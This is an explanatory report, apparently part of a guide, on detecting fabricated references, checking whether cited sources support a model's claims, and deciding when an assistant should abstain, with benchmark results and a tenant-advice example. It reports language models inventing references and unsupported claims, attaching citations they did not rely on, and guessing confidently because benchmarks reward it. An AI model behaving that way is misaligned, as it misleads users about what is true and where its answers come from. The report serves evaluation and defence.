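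The easy types, such as an invented conference, a publication year in the future, or a DOI (a permanent code that identifies a publication) that leads nowhere, need at most one lookup. The medium types require comparing several fields, as when a real title appears with another paper's authors. The hard types include wholly invented papers with realistic details, and real titles changed by a word or two, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for the famous 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need".

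The main comparison covers twelve language models, which judged each entry from memory, and a simple DOI lookup. The table shows some of these, along with three checkers that use databases. "Caught" is the share of faulty entries the checker flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of correct entries it flagged. The last column gives the precision if 2% of references are faulty.

| Checker | Caught | False alarms | Precision at 2% |
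|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15.4% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 22.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41.1% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70.2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 47.8% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 3.7% | 35% |

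*Results on the 1,119 entries of the public development set. The precision figures for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 with lookups and the last row follow from the other two columns.*

Most of these runs date from 5 May 2026, the two Claude rows from 2 September, and the last row from 21 September. They include none of today's leading models. In a smaller test on 100 entries, the newer GPT-5.5 flagged 64% of the faulty entries and none of the correct ones, but there were only about 30 of those.

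The false-alarm rates range from 0.043 to 0.702. The DOI lookup has the lowest rate, but it flags few references, whether correct or wrong. A reference with the wrong authors can still have a valid DOI, and about half of the correct entries have no DOI to check. The language models had the most trouble with errors that take exact knowledge of the record to detect. GPT-5.1 caught every invented venue but only 45% of the swapped author lists.

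### When few references are faulty

If 2% of 10,000 references were faulty, Sonnet 4.6 would catch 183 of the 200 faulty ones but also flag 1,578 correct ones, so a person would have to examine 1,761 flags. Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise only 585 flags, but it would catch just 95 of the faulty references and miss the other 105. Which is better depends on how much checking people can do and how much harm a missed faulty reference causes. Kim and colleagues recommend that a person review every flag.

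The 2% base rate is Rao and colleagues' estimate for papers submitted to conferences, where people have usually gone over the reference list. In a sample of real submissions they checked, the rate was indistinguishable from zero. The rate may be very different for an application that checks its own model's output. Earlier work that Rao and colleagues cite found that models writing references from memory invented between 14% and 95% of them. At a base rate of 30%, the same checker, Opus 4.7, would have a precision of 72% instead of 11%.

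### Why one missing record proves little

With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more errors, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. For Sonnet 4.6, which could call bibtex-updater as a tool, the false alarm rate more than tripled, to 43%. Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned no results.

To isolate that rule, the researchers wrote a program that searched the databases Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for each title, and they applied different rules to the same results.

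| Rule | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 84% | 73% |
| Flag if most databases have no match | 42% | 20% |
| Flag only if all three have no match | 25% | 5% |

No database lists every source. arXiv, for instance, holds papers that authors post there, so a real journal article may be missing from it. The first rule counts a missing article as evidence that the reference was invented. The last rule avoids most of these false alarms, but it misses any faulty reference with a real title, because the title search succeeds even when the entry names the wrong authors or venue.

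A good rule therefore flags a reference if no database has it or if a database has it with contradictory details. The program bibtex-updater, written by one of the benchmark's creators, works roughly this way. It searches several databases, picks the closest record, and compares it with the reference field by field. If it finds neither a match nor a contradiction, it gives no verdict. Together, the two conditions catch 82% of the errors, with about the same false-alarm rate as the strictest rule in the table.

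A lookup that fails is also different from one that finds no record. During the evaluation, a fourth database, Semantic Scholar, rejected every request that used the researchers' access key. A checker that records such a rejection as "no record found" would flag real papers whenever a database was down.

### Two stages

The best result came from running two checkers in sequence. Bibtex-updater examined all 1,119 entries, accepted 498 and flagged 384. The 237 it couldn't resolve went to a language model that could make up to five lookups for each. With Sonnet 4.6 as that model, the combination caught 99.0% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the correct entries. On a held-out set of 831 entries, it caught the same share of errors but wrongly flagged 5.8% of the correct entries. If 2% of entries contained errors, that increase would lower the share of flags that were right from 35% to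 about 26%.

Kim and colleagues describe these figures as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater and the benchmark together. The benchmark's list of errors partly mirrors the program's steps. The choice of correct entries also favours the program, since the researchers accepted a reference as correct only after finding its title in at least two databases. This made the benchmark unlikely to include real but obscure papers, which a database checker is most likely to reject.

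The second stage also contributed less than it appears to. Of the 237 entries it received, Sonnet 4.6 flagged 151, cleared two and left 84 undecided. The headline result counts those 84 as flagged, so flagging all 237 without a model would have changed only two outcomes. Flagging the undecided entries worked because nearly every entry that the first stage couldn't settle was faulty, which is much less likely with ordinary references.

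In a test on biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, bibtex-updater reached a decision on only 29% of the correct references, partly because its matching rules suit the author names and venues of machine learning papers. The second stage had to handle the rest. The two stages together still caught 97.5% of the errors, but their false-alarm rate rose to 18.9%.

### Clean references and real ones

Deliberately altered references are tidier than those in actual papers. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on both kinds. Its generated set contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 deliberately altered or invented ones. Its real-world set, collected from papers and verified by hand, contains 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones.

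| Checker | False alarms, generated set | False alarms, real-world set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% |
| GPTZero (a commercial checker) | 17% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% |
| CiteAudit's own checker | 4% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 rejected none of the 3,586 real references in the generated set, but it rejected 1,379 of the 2,889 in the other set, so choosing it based on the first result alone would have been a mistake. The paper describes the results on the two sets as strongly consistent, but the false-alarm rates of GPT-5.2, GPTZero and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ widely between them. The models are also about a year old.

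Shi and colleagues' own checker first looks for a reference in its memory of those it has already verified. If the reference isn't there, the checker searches the web, and if the result is inconclusive, it consults scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. A language model compares the reference with the search results. The checker caught 95% of the faulty references in the real-world set. Its memory may be a weak point because it accepts any reference whose embedding is similar enough to a stored one, so a copy of a verified reference with one word of the title changed might pass without any search.

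The researchers also investigated why strong commercial models did so poorly. They found that telling a model to search in its web interface didn't reliably produce a verifiable search. An application can avoid this problem by running the lookups in its own code and giving the model the results.

### The same model with different results

The wording of the prompt can also affect the results of a checker based on a language model. Kim and colleagues tried four versions of their prompt on 150 entries. GPT-5.1 flagged 58% of the correct references with the standard version and 21% with a shorter one, but the shorter version also reduced the share of errors it caught from 91% to 72%. The ranking of the four models tested hardly changed, so a published comparison may help a developer choose between models even if its false-alarm rates don't hold for the developer's own prompt.

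The results can shift even when the developer changes nothing. The researchers tested two Claude models in May and again in September 2026, using the same model names, prompt, entries and settings. Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 91%. The researchers attribute the change to the endpoint, the online service that runs the model behind a fixed name. At a 2% base rate, Opus 4.7's precision would have fallen from about 18% to 11%. A developer could detect such a change by running the checker on a fixed set of known references every few weeks.

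Models also can't recognize papers published after their training data ends. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate was 76%. When the researchers added a reminder of the training cutoff and an instruction not to guess, the false alarms disappeared, but GPT-5.1 answered "uncertain" for 94% of the new papers and 53% of the older ones. The same changes were more useful with Sonnet 4.6, which answered "uncertain" for 49% of the new papers and 9% of the older ones.

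### Invented or just inaccurate

Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types concern works that exist, such as a real paper listed under the wrong conference. These errors make up about a quarter of the faulty entries. The two-stage checker flags nearly all of them, while bibtex-updater alone flags only about 60%, so bibtex-updater scores higher if flagging such an entry counts as a false accusation. Conferences that screen reference lists disagree on which errors justify a flag.

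An application can avoid having to choose if its checker reports which field disagreed with the record as well as giving a verdict. If the venue is wrong, the program can often copy the correct one from the database, but it has nothing to copy if the reference matches no record.

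## How does a system check that the source supports the claim?

A support check splits an answer into separate claims, rates how well the cited passage supports each one, and blocks the answer if the ratings are too low. Comparing claims with passages is the hard part, and the best detectors of unsupported claims score about 80% on the main public test, where guessing would score 50%.

A system needs this check even when the prompt contains the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarize a document. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

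### From answer to verdict

Suppose the charity lets its assistant write longer answers and name a page after each sentence. A tenant asks about getting a deposit back, and the model writes:

> The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days and list any deductions in writing (deposits page). Keep your receipt (deposits page). If the money is late, write to the landlord before going to court (disputes page).

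The first sentence contains a false claim and a true one, so the program starts by splitting the answer into statements that it can judge separately. According to *GSAR* (2026), the open-source evaluation package RAGAS splits answers this way and has an LLM judge work out what fraction of the statements the retrieved text supports. Splitting can introduce errors. In "It is due within 21 days", the judge can't tell what is due unless the splitter replaces "it" with "the deposit", and a splitter that drops "if the money is late" changes the advice.

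The program then pairs each claim with its cited passage and gives the pair a score between 0 (no support) and 1 (full support). The scores here are invented:

| Claim | Cited page | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days. | deposits | 0.05 |
| The landlord must list any deductions in writing. | deposits | 0.97 |
| The tenant should keep the receipt. | deposits | 0.96 |
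| If the money is late, the tenant should write to the landlord before going to court. | disputes | 0.98 |

Some checkers search for the evidence themselves. The commercial tool in *Deepchecks* (2026) finds the passages most relevant to each statement and scores the statement against them. This tests whether the answer is grounded, but not whether the citations are right, because the support may come from a page that the answer didn't cite.

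Finally, the program combines the scores and compares the result with a threshold, say 0.7. The average here is 0.74, so the answer passes and the tenant gets the wrong deadline. The lowest score is 0.05, so a program that used the minimum would block the answer. The longer an answer is, the less one false claim lowers the average. Using the minimum avoids this problem, but each extra claim adds another chance of rejecting a correct answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) counts a whole answer as unfaithful in its benchmark if one sentence is unsupported. The charity should probably do the same for legal deadlines.

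### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures of how well a system cites come from a 2023 benchmark called ALCE, which *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines them concisely. Citation recall is the percentage of sentences that their cited passages entail, meaning that anyone who accepts the passages must accept the sentence. Citation precision is the percentage of citations that help to support their sentence. (This is a different measure from a guardrail's precision.)

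In the answer above, the cited pages fully support two of the three sentences, so citation recall is 67%. Suppose the model corrects the deadline but also cites the repairs page for the last sentence, although that page doesn't mention late deposits. Recall rises to 100%, but only three of the four citations help, so citation precision is 75%. A model could get high recall by citing every page after every sentence, but its precision would be low.

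ALCE uses a model instead of human readers to calculate both recall and precision. The model's verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. It had the most trouble with irrelevant citations. It found 75.6% of them, but a third of the citations it called irrelevant were not. The ALCE paper attributes this to the model's inability to recognize partial support. A passage that supports half a sentence doesn't entail the whole sentence, so the model can't distinguish it from a passage that supports none of the sentence.

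### Word overlap and embedding similarity

The cheapest way to score a claim is to count how many of its words occur in the source:

score = |claim words ∩ source words| / |claim words|

The score is the number of distinct words that occur in both texts divided by the number of distinct words in the claim. Suppose the claim is "The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days" and the deposits page has "A landlord must return the deposit within 21 days". The claim has eight distinct words (the, landlord, must, return, deposit, within, 30 and days), and all but "30" occur in the source, so the false claim scores 7/8, or 0.875.

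The correct answer "You should get your money back in three weeks" shares no words with the page's sentence and scores 0, so no threshold can accept it and reject the false answer.

A rule that compares numbers would catch "30" here, but it can miss an invented number or name that appears in the source for another reason. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined the values that models filled in when they called software tools during a conversation. Depending on the test set, 51% to 57% of the invented values appeared somewhere in the conversation. About a fifth to a quarter of the genuine values did not, often because the model had correctly derived them, for example by converting a date. Given one invented and one genuine value, word matching would pick out the invented one 67% to 73% of the time, compared with 93% to 97% for the paper's own detector.

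Embedding similarity handles paraphrases better. The program compares the embeddings of the claim and the passage, as in retrieval. But texts on the same subject get similar embeddings, so a claim with "within 30 days" can match a passage with "within 21 days".

*The Semantic Illusion* (December 2025) found that the method's success depends heavily on the kind of error. On a set with artificial hallucinations, the average score was 0.493 for hallucinated answers and 0.110 for faithful ones, with no overlap between the two groups. On HaluEval, a set of wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request, the averages were 0.332 and 0.302, and the threshold calibrated for that set flagged every faithful answer. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful answers, so the answers contained enough information to tell faithful from hallucinated ones.

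### Entailment models and LLM judges

An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and classifies whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. The model is trained on many labelled pairs, so it can match "three weeks" with "21 days" and detect that "30 days" is a contradiction. Microsoft built its detector this way because a general LLM, when asked whether an answer was grounded, had missed too many unsupported claims.

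Entailment models can be small and fast. In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) trained models that classify text instead of generating it. These models came close to GPT-4o's accuracy and responded orders of magnitude faster.

Many such models can read only a short text. The detector in *ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) takes 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page, so a search step has to choose what it reads. If the deposits page says that deposits are returned within 21 days and a later section makes an exception for lodgers, the search may return only the first passage, and a wrong answer to a lodger will score well. Small models also have trouble with claims that take several steps to check. For example, the page doesn't contain the dates in the claim that a tenant who moved out on 1 March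 should have the deposit by 22 March, so the model has to add 21 days to the first date to check the second.

An LLM judge can read a long document, do calculations and explain its verdict. It is also slower and more expensive, and its results depend on the prompt and may vary between runs for the same answer. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested 12 general models and one specialized checker on examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. The largest models did best when the prompt included a few worked examples, which earlier comparisons had often left out. Small specialized models still had room to improve on complex reasoning.

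A newer option is the decision model, Hobbs and Hinson's term for a model that answers a closed question with a probability instead of text. Several companies released such models in 2026, and they hold the top five places on the leaderboard for the test discussed below.

### Amazon Bedrock's grounding check

Developers can also pay for a ready-made support check, such as the one included in the guardrails of Amazon Bedrock, a service for building LLM applications. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the application sends the source, the user's question and the response, and the service returns two scores. The grounding score measures whether the source supports the response, and the relevance score measures whether the response answers the question.

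"The landlord must return the deposit within 21 days" would be grounded but irrelevant as an answer to the subletting question. AWS gives a subtler example of an ungrounded response. A bank's source text lists a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments, and a customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card. The response "23.99%" is relevant but ungrounded, because the figure in the source is for late payments.

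The developer sets a threshold for each score, from 0 to 0.99. AWS doesn't allow 1 because it would block everything. If both thresholds are 0.7, the service blocks a response when either score is below 0.7, unless the developer has chosen only to report the result. AWS suggests a high threshold for uses such as customer-facing finance, where wrong answers do more harm, but a higher threshold also blocks more responses, including some correct ones.

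The check has two tiers. Classic, the default, lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. Both "I'm sorry to hear that" and "by 22 March" could therefore count against an answer. Classic supports English, French and Spanish. Standard is meant for responses with reasoning or conversational content, for which AWS recommends starting with both thresholds at 0.7. It scores different wordings of the same answer more consistently, but it is available in fewer regions and the developer must let AWS process requests across regions.

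The same response can get different scores in the two tiers, so a threshold that works in one may not work in the other. Developers can change tiers by accident when they update the guardrail through the API, because an update replaces the whole configuration and resets the tier to Classic if none is specified. The assistant could then start rejecting good answers after an unrelated change.

Both tiers allow up to 100,000 characters for the source, 1,000 for the question and 5,000 for the response. A tenant who pastes a landlord's long letter into the question could easily exceed the limit.

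If the application supplies several sources, the service scores the response against all of them together. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, 21 days, but cites the repairs page. The answer should still score well because the deposits page is among the sources, even though the cited page doesn't support it. To test the citation, the charity would have to make a separate request for each claim and supply only the cited page.

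AWS warns that when a response is streamed (shown to the user while the model is still writing), the user may receive an entire irrelevant response before the service marks it as irrelevant. The service checks relevance in chunks and treats the whole response as relevant if any chunk is, so it can't mark a response as irrelevant until it has checked the last chunk.

### Google's and Microsoft's checks

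Google's version returns citations as well as a score. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, it treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as grounded only if the supplied passages support all of it. It doesn't check sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Here is what I found". In Google's example, a two-sentence answer about the film *Titanic* correctly names the director, then says the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The second sentence gets no citation because Pitt wasn't in the film. The answer scores 0.54, which fits Google's description of the score as a rough estimate of the fraction of supported claims.

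A citation threshold, 0.6 by default, sets the minimum confidence for attaching a passage to a sentence. The service's citations can still be wrong. In another of Google's examples, the sentence "It was released in 1997" has a citation to a passage that describes the ship and the sinking but doesn't include the year, which appears twice in the other passage. This may be an error in the documentation, but if the output is real, the answer got a support score of 0.99 with a citation that doesn't support its claim.

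Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a check that returns a yes-or-no verdict. Developers choose a medical or generic domain, and either summarization or question answering as the task. A slower mode explains the verdict, but customers must connect their own GPT model to use it. The service can also rewrite the faulty text to match the source. The check works only in English, and Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists it as a preview.

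| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Grounding score and relevance score | Support score and citations | Grounded or ungrounded |
| Longest source | 100,000 characters | 200 passages of 10,000 characters | 55,000 characters |
| Longest answer | 5,000 characters | 4,096 words and full stops | 7,500 characters |

None of the three companies documents an error rate for its check. Shelf, which sells knowledge management software, tested Microsoft's check on a set that included deliberately mismatched answers. The check caught 35% of them, and 27% of its flags were wrong. The test is undated and may have used an old version, so the charity would learn more by testing a few hundred of its own answers on whichever service it is considering.

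### How accurate the detectors are

The most widely used test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its test set has 29,320 claims. Its measure is balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) writes out in full:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims passed / all supported claims + unsupported claims stopped / all unsupported claims)

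A check that passed everything would get 50%, however few of the claims were unsupported. The leaderboard averages the result over the eleven collections.

In November 2026 the best system on the leaderboard was nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter decision model, at 79.45%. A 9-billion-parameter version scored 77.8%. Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, scored 79.51%, a tie with nimble-v4-max. They also ran an unnamed frontier model as a judge on about a tenth of the claims. It scored 79.63%, and GauntletScore scored 80.00% on the same claims. Small detectors seem to be only two or three points behind the most capable models. Hobbs and Hinson also cite RAIM, a panel of ten small open models, which was about 2.9 points less accurate than a frontier judge on other data, at about 1/64 of the price.

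Models with similar balanced accuracy can make different errors. GauntletScore uses two cheaper decision models along with a frontier model. The cheaper models each passed about 89% of the supported claims and about 33% of the unsupported ones. The frontier model was stricter, stopping more unsupported claims but also rejecting more supported ones. If a wrong deadline is much worse for tenants than an unnecessary "please call us", a charity that advises them should prefer the stricter model even at the same balanced accuracy.

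GauntletScore also offers some evidence that splitting claims helps. It breaks each claim into parts and has its models check each part separately. On summaries of full-length news articles, which often have several sentences, it scored 76%, compared with 67% and 66% for the two decision models reading each summary whole. On claims taken from Wikipedia, it scored 82%, below the 86% of one of those models. The system also differs from its component models in other ways, so splitting may not explain all of the gain on news summaries. Hobbs and Hinson work for the company that makes it.

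Scores on LLM-AggreFact have hardly risen in a year. *HalluGuard* reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general open-weight model, in October 2025. Faulty labels may be part of the reason. Seo and colleagues found that about 16% of the data in their own collection was ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change the ranking of models. ExpertQA, one of LLM-AggreFact's eleven collections, may have the same problem, because GauntletScore and the six best systems on the leaderboard all score between 59% and 61% on it.

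Small differences between detectors mean little. Hobbs and Hinson's margin of error spans about two points. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trained detectors five times with different random starting points and found that one favourable run was not enough to show that size made a difference.

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built TRIVIA+, a benchmark that is closer to a RAG application. It has 3,224 answers from three models, with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. The models made the errors on their own, and 35% of the answers contain at least one. Trained annotators were individually right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six opinions on each answer.

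The table compares an LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on each set. "Caught" is the share of faulty answers that the detector flagged, and "right" is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Test set | Judge: caught | Judge: right | Trained model: caught | Trained model: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (errors made on request) | 87% | 78% | 99% | 99.9% |
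| RAGTruth (natural errors) | 86% | 48% | 70% | 64% |
| TRIVIA+ (natural errors) | 82% | 60% | 77% | 58% |

The trained model was nearly perfect on HaluEval, probably because errors written on request have a recognizable style. Both detectors did much worse on natural errors. A vendor that tests its detector only on errors written on request will overestimate how well it works.

The trained model and the judge both did worse on long sources. F1, which combines the two columns for each detector, fell from 0.725 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.504 on those over 5,000 for the trained model, and from 0.712 to 0.621 for the judge. The judge dates from 2024, and today's models should do better, though the frontier model's result on LLM-AggreFact suggests that the problem remains.

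A benchmark also overstates detectors' accuracy if a language model supplied its labels. Chen and colleagues gave an LLM judge a few worked examples, and its F1 was 0.692 against human labels but 0.929 against labels from an LLM.

### Whether the model used the passage it cites

A passage can support a claim even if the model didn't rely on that passage to write it. For example, the model may state the 21-day rule from its training and then attach whichever passage looks right. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, and they distinguish a citation's correctness (the document supports the statement) from its faithfulness (the model relied on the document). In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness.

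Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited one after each sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from one sentence of the answer, added them to the end of a passage the answer hadn't cited, and asked the question again. The passage the model had originally cited was still in the prompt, so a model that chose citations by meaning had no reason to switch.

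In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the words "Heath Ledger plays the" were added to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead.

On three Wikipedia-based question sets, about 13% of the citations moved to the doctored passage, compared with 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better, and one was slightly worse. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven points.

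This is indirect evidence of which sources a model used. A citation that changes evidently depended on the wording, but one that stays the same may still have been added after the answer was written. The rates could also be quite different for larger models.

A correct citation is enough for a tenant who only wants to confirm the deadline, because it leads to the right sentence even if it isn't faithful. Faithfulness matters more to the charity when it edits a page. If the deadline changes to 14 days, a model that answers from memory may still write 21. A good support check would stop that answer, but the tenant would still have no deadline. The charity can test for this in advance by changing the number in a copy of the page and seeing whether the answer changes too.

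### When the source is wrong

A grounded answer repeats any error in its source, so a wrong deadline from an outdated deposits page would pass the support check. Chen and colleagues note a similar limit in their benchmark. It tests whether answers agree with the source, so it covers factual errors only where the source is accurate. If the charity published a new page with the 14-day rule but forgot to delete the old one, a check that pools its sources could find support for both deadlines.

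Automatic correction can make a true answer false. If the only page supplied was the old one, it would change a true "14 days" to "21 days." Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources accurate and to use the most recent ones in fields such as finance. In one of its own examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The new answer matches the source but omits the date, which the customer would need to notice that the figure might be out of date.

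## How does a system decide when not to answer?

A system should answer when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold, and the threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. This rule is easy to derive, but estimating the chance of being right is much harder, and every common method misses some kinds of error.

### The basic rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and an abstention scores 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

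p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above 0, that is, when

p > c / (1 + c)

If the charity thinks one wrong deadline does as much harm as nine right ones do good, c is 9, and the assistant should answer only when p is above 0.9. If c is 1, the threshold is 0.5.

Scoring every abstention as 0 is a simplification. For c = 9, the threshold falls to 0.85 if sending a tenant away scores -0.5, and rises to 0.95 if "please call us" scores +0.5 because it usually leads to good advice.

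### Coverage and error

Raising the threshold prevents some wrong answers but lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Machine learning researchers now study it as selective prediction.

The table gives invented results for 500 tenants' questions. Each answer has a score between 0 and 1, and the application passes only answers that reach the threshold.

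| Threshold | Answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Wrong, as share of answers | Points if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100% | 75 | 15% | −250 |
| 0.6 | 440 | 88% | 44 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 375 | 75% | 24 | 6.4% | 135 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 60% | 12 | 4% | 180 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 40% | 4 | 2% | 160 |

The best threshold is 0.9, which matches the rule. The rule works here because the invented scores are calibrated, meaning about 90% of answers with a score near 0.9 are right. Real scores are often too high, in which case a threshold of 0.9 would let through answers that are right much less than 90% of the time.

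The net score from Artificial Analysis sets the penalty c to 1. If c were 9, the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% right and 12% wrong answers, would score about −29, below the 0 a model would get by declining every question. It might have declined more often if it had been told about such a penalty. Accuracy alone can also mislead. In an earlier 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% right, but came third on net score with 20, so it must have got about 37% wrong.

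### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Most benchmarks set c to 0, so the threshold is 0 and guessing raises a model's expected score however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a model whose search finds nothing useful can still raise its expected score by guessing.

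*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar pressure from human feedback. People who rate a model's answers during training often prefer confident ones, so the model learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

Kalai and his co-authors propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t), which is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but the formula gives 3. Some national exams already announce such penalties. A model that follows the instruction should answer fewer questions as t rises and be right more often when it does answer. Testers can check this by comparing its results at several thresholds, without asking it to state a probability. The paper leaves open whether existing models behave this way.

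### How well models abstain without a gate

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had answers. The others called for abstention for one of six reasons:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question contains a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
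- The background information lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

One example question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. The researchers created some of the maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems. A small Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was 88% accurate on a sample labelled by people.

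The main measure was recall, or how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall was almost perfect on one set of unanswerable questions and close to zero on MediQ, a medical set. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Training models to reason at length made abstention worse. In a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, abstention recall fell by 24% on average. It fell even on maths and science, the subjects in which the reasoning models had improved most. The models often filled in missing information themselves, and their reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but didn't reflect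 this in their answers.

In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention recall without much loss of precision. The models tested date from the era of GPT-4o and o1, so the benchmark's rates are out of date.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. The models had no documents to consult. Each question offered four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". One version of each question included the right answer among the four, and the other replaced it with a wrong answer, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Each model attempted each version three times.

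| Model | Right, answer listed | Wrong, answer listed | Abstained, answer listed | Abstained, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 21% | 49% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57% | 37% | 6% | 9% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2% |
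| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 48% | 0% | 2% |

*The shares of right and wrong answers are approximate and follow from the paper's abstention rates and overall accuracy.*

Removing the right answer from the options raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra chose a wrong answer about 3% of the time when the right one was listed and 26% of the time when it wasn't. It therefore seems to have chosen wrong answers to many questions it answered correctly when the right answer was listed.

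Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the right answer was on the list, which would give Astra the highest false-abstention rate, at 63%. That seems harsh, because a model without documents may not have known the answer. Under the basic rule, Astra's caution would give it a higher score than Sol unless the penalty for a wrong answer, c, were below about 0.6 points. With c = 1, Astra would score about 31 points per 100 questions when the answer was listed, and Sol about 15. With c = 9, Astra would stay slightly above 0 and Sol would fall to about −320. All of these figures depend on questions that language models wrote and checked. No Arctic specialist reviewed even a sample, so some of the "right" answers may be wrong.

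An instruction to abstain can work well in simple cases. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 100 questions with no supporting text, all of which the models were supposed to decline. Without the instruction, none of the models declined any. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62. An external gate that enforced abstention raised the rate to between 98% and 100% for all three. The test doesn't measure false rejections, because a gate that blocked every answer would also score 100%.

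### Estimating the chance of being right

A gate outside the model needs a score to compare with the threshold. The easiest score to get is the search's distance between the question and the nearest passage. If that distance is large, the charity's pages probably don't cover the question. But the distance mostly reflects how similar the topics are. A page about taking in a lodger could be very close to the subletting question without answering it, and an oddly worded question may seem far from the page that answers it.

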